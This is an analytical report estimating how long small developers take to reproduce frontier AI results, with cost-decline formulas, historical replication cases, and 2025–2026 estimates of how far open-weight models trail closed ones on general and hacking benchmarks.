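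For a small developer building from scratch, it seems reasonable to estimate that the cost of matching an old result falls between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, with most of the direct evidence nearer 2.5. The GPT-2 series, which includes hardware, gives 2.5-fold. For GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match the model two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

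### From a rate to a lag

These rates give an estimate of the from-scratch lag. Suppose a result first cost S dollars, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor r each year. After t years, matching it costs S ÷ rᵗ. A small actor with a fixed budget b can afford it when S ÷ rᵗ = b, which means rᵗ = S ÷ b. Taking logarithms gives the lag L:

L = ln(S/b) ÷ ln r

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). For a hobbyist with $10,000, S/b is 10,000, so the lag is ln 10,000 / ln 2.5 = 9.2 / 0.92 = 10 years. The table also shows the lag for a volunteer group with $1 million.

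| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Hobbyist, $10,000 | Volunteer group, $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a hobbyist could match it in 2033 at the slowest of these rates and in 2027 at the middle one. At the 60-fold rate, the hobbyist would have matched it by mid-2025. GPT-4 took over 4,000 times the compute that the hobbyist can buy, so matching it by then would have required methods to improve about 40-fold a year, far faster than any improvement in the pretraining experiments.

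Because the formula uses the logarithm of the budget, having a hundred times the money only halves the lag in this example. The most important number is r, which is also the one researchers know least about.

The formula assumes that costs fall steadily, which we can check against GPT-2. At 2.5-fold a year, the formula puts the $672 match in the second half of 2023, but Karpathy managed it in 2024. It puts the $300 match in the middle of 2024, more than a year too early. The price then fell fourfold in less than four months, once nanochat had made lowering it a public competition. Costs fall when people work on reducing them, so the formula might be off by a year or so even for a well-studied result. The wait could be much longer for a result that no one tries to copy.

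It also assumes that the first developer spent its money well. OpenAI did not know in 2019 that training on the same text ten times was wasteful, and correcting that mistake made the cost of matching GPT-2 look as though it fell faster than it otherwise would have. A more carefully trained model would leave less waste to remove, so r would be lower.

Another assumption is that the small actor spends its whole budget on one successful run. If four-fifths of the money went to experiments and failed runs instead, the lag would grow by 1.8 years at r = 2.5.

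The least certain assumption is that costs will keep falling for a decade. Patel and Han note that most of the text collections they tested were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Better filtering of a fixed stock of text can only help so much, although developers may be able to add text written by models. But AI agents could speed up the search for better methods. METR tested agents on the speedrun in 2026 and estimated that they were more cost-effective than people only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. That threshold will probably rise as the agents improve.

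### What happens when the frontier keeps moving

The table describes how long it takes to match one fixed result. Meanwhile, the leading companies spend more each year. Suppose that frontier spending grows by a factor g a year, so that a frontier run in year x costs S × gˣ. In a later year t, a small actor can match the frontier of year x if:

S × gˣ ÷ rᵗ⁻ˣ = b

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

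x = (t × ln r − ln(S/b)) ÷ (ln r + ln g)

Each calendar year, x rises by ln r ÷ (ln r + ln g), or 1 ÷ (1 + ln g/ln r). If g is above 1, this is less than one, so the small actor moves forward by less than one frontier-year per year and the lag keeps growing, however fast methods improve.

A reasonable value for g is 3. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute in notable models, and dividing by the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware gives about threefold yearly growth in dollars. The reported costs of GPT-3 ($4.6 million in 2020) and GPT-4 give about 2.8-fold. With g = 3 and r = 2.5, a small actor advances 0.45 frontier-years per calendar year, so it falls about six and a half months further behind every year. If r is 10, it advances 0.68 frontier-years and falls about four months further behind.

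The age of the results a small actor can match now is different from the time it will take to match the newest results. Take a frontier run of $1 billion, roughly the rental cost of Grok 4's compute in mid-2025, with r = 2.5 and g = 3. The formula implies that a hobbyist with $10,000 could then match the frontier of about 5.7 years earlier, in late 2019. But Grok 4 itself would take 12.6 years to match, because it cost so much more than the models of 2019 did. The first estimate is about right, at least for that year, since a hobbyist could comfortably beat GPT-2, from early 2019, for $10,000, but probably couldn't match GPT-3, from 2020.

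### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain the same pattern without assuming any particular rate. They describe a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f combines the computation a dollar buys with the performance a given amount of computation produces. Both improve over time, so f rises. The access effect is the resulting fall in the money needed to reach a given level of performance, which lets more people reach it. The performance effect is the rise in the performance a given amount of money buys. Pilz and colleagues took both terms from Tucker and colleagues (2020), *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

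The garage-developer argument relies on the access effect and tends to leave out the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a constant budget. As f rises, the large company reaches a new ability first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has achieved something better with the same budget, so the individual has gained the old ability but is still behind.

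The formula assumes that everyone has the same access to better methods. Hobbyists could copy GPT-2 so cheaply partly because OpenAI published its design, data and training methods in 2019. OpenAI published almost none of this for GPT-4. If leading companies keep their improvements secret, these spread only through leaks, staff who change jobs, or other people making the same discovery. A small developer's r is then lower than the company's own, and the lag is longer than the formula gives.

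The performance effect stops mattering if performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more money buys the leaders almost nothing, and anyone can catch up. It is unclear whether a given dangerous ability has such a ceiling. If someone only needs a model good enough to do a particular kind of harm, the relevant number is how long that level takes to become affordable, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

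A legal cap on frontier training would be a ceiling of this kind. The companies would stop at a fixed level, and small actors would reach it after roughly L years if r stayed the same, but r might change. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small experiments, and that researchers only discover their worth by running them at scale. If so, a cap would slow both the companies' progress and the progress that garage developers rely on to catch up.

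## How long have small groups taken to reproduce frontier results?

The lag formula depends on uncertain rates, but it can be checked against past attempts to copy frontier results. The useful facts in each case are when the original and the copy appeared, who made the copy, who paid for the compute, how much the original team had published, and how close the copy came. Most copies reach a similar ability by a similar method, and few are exact.

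### Go

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind described the method in detail but did not release the code or the trained network.

Within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written strong chess and Go programs, published an open version called Leela Zero. He estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers ran the practice games on their own computers and sent in the results. Leela Zero was probably stronger than any human within about a year. Facebook's work helped. In May 2018 it released ELF OpenGo, its own copy of the system, trained on about 2,000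 GPUs, and the volunteers added games by that network to their training data.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in February 2019, needed far less compute. It surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $40,000. Wu's employer, the trading firm Jane Street, supplied the chips. Wu estimated that KataGo used one-fiftieth of the compute of comparable methods. Some of his improvements would help any program that learns by playing itself, but others work only for Go. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so none of the reproductions has played against it.

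### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published the design but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear of misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a model of the same size that predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They adapted existing code and recreated OpenAI's training data, which the company had described but not published. Google gave them the computing time, worth about $50,000.

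Gokaslan thought Google wanted to test its systems and see more papers that only its chips made possible. Gokaslan also said that a high-school student could do the same with enough money and the training code Nvidia had since published. But money and the right number of parameters did not guarantee a good copy. In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had announced a model the same size as OpenAI's, also trained on free Google chips, but it was much weaker.

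OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, and the cost of matching it has since fallen below $100.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and reproducing it took much longer. OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the model's design and most of its training settings, but the company did not release the weights or its training software. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the fullest account of who followed OpenAI.

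Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. By September 2022 there were 13, including GPT-3. DeepMind finished a better one, Gopher, only seven months after GPT-3, but it was a larger model of DeepMind's own design and was not released. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

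Even that success is doubtful. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2% of it. OPT-175B only just passed, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. Readers objected that it was much worse in practical use, and in January 2023 Cottier added a note agreeing that it was very likely a significantly weaker model. If so, replication took at least 23 months.

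Rethink Priorities gives these central estimates of what the two projects took:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Estimates of GPT-3's training cost are rough. Cottier puts the final training run at $5 million to $33 million, and the often-quoted $4.6 million is just below that range.

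The price of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year, which is close to the long-run rate for GPT-2. Faster hardware and higher utilisation explain about 5.6-fold of that fall. Meta used A100s, which had 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's V100s and rented for a similar price. Reported utilisation rose from 21% to 47%, though developers may measure it differently.

Other rich companies could have moved faster. Google had the money and the chips, yet it took about 18 months to finish a model that beat GPT-3. Cottier attributes this to Google not having made scaling up language models a priority. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's publications, it would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18, for anyone else to find out what a model of this size could do. Public interest in GPT-3 took off only in July 2020, about seven weeks after the paper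 came out, when early users began posting examples of it writing computer code.

### Who was missing from the list

Cottier is 85% confident that no academic group, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had made a GPT-3-like model on its own in those two years. All the known ones came from companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships with such companies. One of the smallest developers, the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, had raised about $34.5 million before it announced its model. Hundreds of researchers from many institutions worked on BLOOM, which appeared in July 2022, but the AI company Hugging Face led the work, and French state agencies gave computing time worth about $3.4 million.

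The closest attempt by an independent group was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, an online collective that Leahy co-founded in 2020 to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI finished training the model in January 2022, 20 months after OpenAI's paper. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, took between a sixth and a third of the compute, depending on the estimate, and performed clearly worse. EleutherAI spent nothing on it. The group started on free Google chips, which were not enough, and then CoreWeave, a company that was setting up a cloud-computing business, lent it GPUs. In return, CoreWeave got its hardware tested and learned what customers would need to train large models.

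Rethink Priorities says EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it was short of GPUs, as CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, told Cottier that the group probably could have reproduced GPT-3 with more GPUs, but he put the chance that it had the skills and lacked only compute at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was too high because the group had never faced the problems that come with a full-size training run, but still put the chance above 20%.

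### Skill as a second barrier

Cottier ranks expertise second to compute among the obstacles. The hard part was engineering, because a model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip. Engineers have to divide it between hundreds of chips, keep them busy and find the fault when training goes wrong. About 40% of team members in the study worked on this kind of infrastructure. One researcher told Cottier that universities struggle to hire such engineers because the work differs from PhD work and earns little academic credit. Cottier estimates that a core team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

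Skill and money can partly replace each other, because a skilled team wastes less compute. Cottier's model of this trade-off says how much computation Q a total budget B buys:

Q = B × U ÷ (K × D × p)

p is the rental list price of one operation on a chip running at full speed, and U is utilisation. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so K = 2 means that experiments and failures use as much compute as the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, which is lower for teams that own their chips or rent them long-term. The term U ÷ (K × D) measures how well a team turns money into training, and Cottier calls it the talent factor.

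At 2022 prices, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost about $816,000 if the chips ran at full speed and no compute went to experiments. A team with $1 million would therefore have needed a talent factor (its cost efficiency relative to this ideal) of 0.82. It could have reached this with 50% utilisation, half its compute in the final run, and its own hardware at 30% of the rental price, but Cottier believed that only the top AI companies could do this. A team with $10 million would have needed a factor of only 0.08, which four people with two years of combined experience could reach while renting their chips and using only a fifth of their compute for the final run.

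By its own figures, EleutherAI reached 38% utilisation and used two-thirds of its compute for the final run, so K in the same formula was 1.5. If it had rented chips for a year at Google's usual 37% discount, its talent factor would have been 0.40, and a copy of GPT-3 would have cost about $2 million, twice the small actor's limit. Repeating the calculation with H100s at $3 an hour and no discount gives about $1 million, so a well-run volunteer group has become able to afford GPT-3's original recipe only about six years after OpenAI published it.

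A group without EleutherAI's experience would pay much more. Stella Biderman, another leading member, told Cottier that the group had already trained several models of one to six billion parameters, had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at the big companies, and still "probably got a bit lucky". An industry researcher told Cottier that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for trial runs as for the final run. At 38% utilisation, copying GPT-3 would then cost more than $7 million, even at 2026 prices.

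Better methods have made reproduction easier. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if trained on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using a third of the compute. Cottier estimated that the final training run would then cost just under $1 million on rented chips, and judged in December 2022 that EleutherAI could probably do it if it collected enough text. The lag formula gives nearly the same date, since a $12 million run, a $1 million budget and a 2.7-fold yearly fall in cost imply a wait of 2.5 years from May 2020. Both estimates leave out the cost of experiments, and EleutherAI did not test them. It turned to smaller models for research, including the Pythia family.

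Published software also helps. OpenAI kept its training code private, but Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for dividing a large model between many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the makers of BLOOM all used it. Black found such tools frustrating but was glad to have them. Published software does little to help a small group recruit, however. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, so hiring three of them would cost more than the small actor's entire compute budget, and a small group has to find people who will work for little or nothing.

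### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it published almost nothing about the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and o1 scored 79.2%.

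DeepSeek is not a small developer. It later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, which a volunteer group could afford, but that training started from the company's own base model, whose final training run had cost nearly $6 million. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models that had some of its ability and could run on home computers, but the people who ran them had not built them from scratch.

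R1 is also an example of fast copying from little published detail. Several other companies released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had rebuilt the method in about two weeks. If so, there was almost no lag for a company with enough chips and skilled staff.

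### Images

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and published a paper on its method but not the code or weights. Stable Diffusion followed in August. A research group at LMU Munich had published Stable Diffusion's method before DALL·E 2 was announced, so the model was as much a competitor as a reproduction. Stability AI, a London startup, paid for the training, which took about 150,000 A100 hours, worth about $600,000. Stable Diffusion's pictures were similar in quality to DALL·E 2's, but it followed complicated descriptions less reliably. It could run on a gaming GPU.

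The Munich group also used OpenAI's work directly. Stable Diffusion interprets the user's description with part of CLIP, a network whose weights OpenAI released in 2021, so the group did not have to train that part itself.

### Protein structures

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP14, the fourteenth round of a biennial contest to predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. DeepMind outlined the method at the contest's conference but did not publish it in full until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a team led from the University of Washington published its own program, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021).

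The team knew five general features of DeepMind's design, such as its use of an attention mechanism to relate distant parts of the chain, and tried many ways of combining them. Unlike DeepMind's design, the team's best version processed the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional shape side by side, passing information between them throughout. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the real shape, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off the team's chart. The claim in UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance is therefore a little generous.

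Part of the gap may come from hardware. The chips had too little memory for large proteins, so Baek and colleagues trained on fragments totalling 260 amino acids at a time. They also made each prediction in a single pass, which took about ten minutes on a gaming GPU for smaller proteins, whereas DeepMind had used several GPUs for days. The team was experienced, and its leader, David Baker, had run the second-best group in the contest. Microsoft donated computing time, and several foundations and public agencies paid for other parts of the work.

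Once DeepMind had published the full method, academics got closer. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the OpenFold project retrained AlphaFold 2 on 44 A100s. The copy averaged 73.8 on 90 proteins and parts of proteins from the next contest, compared with 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. But the copy was not built from scratch. The team judged that too expensive, so it used DeepMind's weights to produce some of the training data.

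AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules, came out in May 2024. DeepMind published the method but not the code at first, and it did not allow commercial use. According to MIT News, this set off a worldwide race to build a version that companies could use. MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November, six months after AlphaFold 3. The MIT Jameel Clinic, the university's centre for AI in health, called it the first academic model to reach that level of accuracy. Its developers told the clinic that scale was the biggest challenge, because academic experiments in the field usually run on only a handful of GPUs. They got the additional computing power from the US Department of Energy and Genesis Therapeutics, a drug company.

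OpenFold3, a university-led project, took longer. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University launched it on 28 October 2025. That was more than 17 months after AlphaFold 3. Industry researchers worked on it alongside academics, according to the consortium's announcement on Business Wire. OpenFold reported that this first version, a preview, was the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, but still listed "full parity" across all types of molecule as future work. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium (2026) announced a major update and released the training data, so others can check and repeat the work.

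### Who paid

| Original | Copy | Lag | Made by | Compute from | Published before the copy | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Oct 2017) | Leela Zero | About 1 year | Volunteers | The volunteers | Method | Probably above the best humans |
| AlphaGo Zero (Oct 2017) | KataGo (Feb 2019) | 16 months | One programmer | Jane Street | Method | Beat the best earlier open copy |
| GPT-2 (Feb 2019) | Brown University copy (Aug 2019) | 6 months | Two students | Google | Design, smaller versions | About equal |
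| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-NeoX-20B (Feb 2022) | 20 months | EleutherAI | CoreWeave | Design, most settings | Clearly worse |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months | Meta | Meta | Design, most settings | 2% lower on tests, worse in use |
| AlphaFold 2 (Nov 2020) | RoseTTAFold (July 2021) | 7 months | University of Washington | Microsoft and others | Outline only | 80.3 against 90.2 |
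| DALL·E 2 (Apr 2022) | Stable Diffusion (Aug 2022) | 4 months | LMU Munich and startups | Stability AI | Method | Similar pictures, weaker on complex requests |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Boltz-1 (Nov 2024) | 6 months | MIT | Genesis Therapeutics, US government | Method | Similar accuracy |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | OpenFold3 preview (Oct 2025) | 17 months | Columbia-led consortium | Consortium and partners | Method, then restricted code | Equal on some molecules |
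| o1 (Sept 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 4 months | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Almost nothing | About equal in mathematics |

Only Leela Zero had no corporate or state sponsor, though its volunteers used games played by Facebook's network. No group on the list reproduced a leading language model without a sponsor. Sponsors give for their own reasons, such as testing new chips, and can stop when those reasons no longer apply or when they run short of chips themselves, as CoreWeave did.

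Some of these groups could have managed without a sponsor. The final runs for KataGo and the students' GPT-2 each cost about $50,000 or less. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 V100s, which would have cost about $130,000 at $3 an hour, and Stable Diffusion's compute was worth $600,000. A volunteer group with $1 million could have paid for any of these runs, but not for a second attempt at Stable Diffusion. At these prices, the premise of the garage-developer argument largely holds, since capable small teams caught up or came close within about a year and a half. But no small actor could have paid the $6 million for OPT-175B or the $3.4 million for BLOOM.

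### Narrow fields and general models

Small groups seem to do better in narrow fields, and cost is probably the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. That is about 1% of GPT-3's total and less than the 5 × 10²¹ FLOP a hobbyist can buy for $10,000 in 2026. Universities also had the expertise and a large public database of known protein shapes to train on. Contests such as CASP made it easy to tell how good a copy was.

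The compute a result requires predicts the lag better than the breadth of its field does. GPT-2 was a general model, but two students copied it in six months because the run was cheap. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but it took a similar order of compute to GPT-3, and the volunteers needed about a year and some help from Facebook to reproduce it. Protein prediction is becoming more expensive too. The open models that Drug Discovery Online (2025) lists as following AlphaFold 3 include one from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, one from a startup that raised $70 million in a single funding round, and a successor to Boltz-1 that MIT built with a publicly traded company.

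How much the original team published seems to matter less. DeepSeek took four months to match a method OpenAI had kept secret, while nobody copied GPT-3 for 23 months, although its design was public. Cottier estimates that publishing all the training settings of a GPT-3-like model saves a copier only 1–20% of the total compute. But DeepSeek and the University of Washington team were already experts with good hardware. An amateur would depend much more on a published recipe, as hobbyists who train GPT-2 do.

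These ten famous cases are a small and biased sample. Groups that fail to reproduce a result seldom write about it, so the typical wait is probably longer than the table suggests. Most of the quick copies also involved runs that cost less than $1 million, so they are a poor guide to frontier models that cost hundreds of times more. GPT-3 is the closer precedent, but Grok 4 took more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3.

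## How far do downloadable models trail the closed frontier?

A small group that cannot afford to reproduce a leading model can still download one. How close that brings the group to the frontier depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates of this gap from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from researchers' choice of tests, and some from how they convert scores into months.

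### Turning scores into months

A common method sets a threshold at every five percentage points on a benchmark and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was the first open-weight model to cross several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, so each of them counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

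The lag can be defined as how long ago the best closed models were only as good as today's best open-weight models, or as how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. A government that wants to know how soon anyone will be able to download the equal of a new closed model needs the second, forward-looking figure, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model catches up. Estimating it only from recent closed models that have already been matched would make the lag look too short, because the slower matches haven't happened yet. Most published figures therefore use the first, backward-looking definition.

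*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking lag with figures from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the backward-looking lag was 93 days. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so the forward-looking lag was still unknown.

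The lag also depends on the day of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model appeared. If a new open-weight leader arrived every two months and was always three months behind on its release, the lag would swing between three and five months and average four. Lags measured on the day of release therefore tend to be lower than averages over a period.

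### Tests of general ability

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

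DeepSeek-V2 scored one point lower than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but Epoch AI counted this as a match because the difference was not statistically significant. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule gave the average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed the higher score on Epoch AI's best estimate.

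Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 is probably slightly worse, but the margins of error overlap, so it may be as good. Six months is the better estimate of how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model will probably be as good.

In spring 2026, researchers applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks. They found that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, where developers could see the questions. The lag was eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions the testers mostly kept secret.

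The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a long lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newly released open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

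pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

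CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and found a lag of only 3.4 months for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, level with GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

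Raschka's figures are also at the low end. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December 2026 and 177 days behind two days later. So the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the leading American one.

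A wider comparison of the two countries gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, which had briefly closed the gap.

### Tests of hacking ability

Government testers have looked most closely at hacking, because a model that finds and uses flaws in software is dangerous in the wrong hands. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

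The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

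The second part used simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

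AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's July assessment found GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a four-month lag that is consistent with the short-task result.

Neither estimate shows how long open-weight models would take to match the best closed models of that summer. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar ones.

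The two institutes tested this together in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which measures how well models can write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer, for 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, those models gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

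K3 also reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The network has no defenders and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected company.

The joint test doesn't measure the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier scores give a minimum. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it measured 41% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Both models date from April, so K3 was at least three months behind on this test and probably more. This is consistent with Raschka's figure of 95 days for general ability, because hacking was one of the subjects in which the leaders had improved most during those months.

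In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months on a version of its index that covers only hacking. The top open-weight model on that version was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

By December an open-weight model had gone beyond the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new, better-protected networks as Mythos 5, the closed frontier model of June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July, although downloadable models had become better at hacking.

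*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A hacking test on those weights may therefore understate how close Moonshot can come to the closed frontier.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Published | Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Best at each date since 2023 | 3.5 months |
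| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Spring 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | Best at each threshold | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | Best at each threshold | 8–10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
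| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
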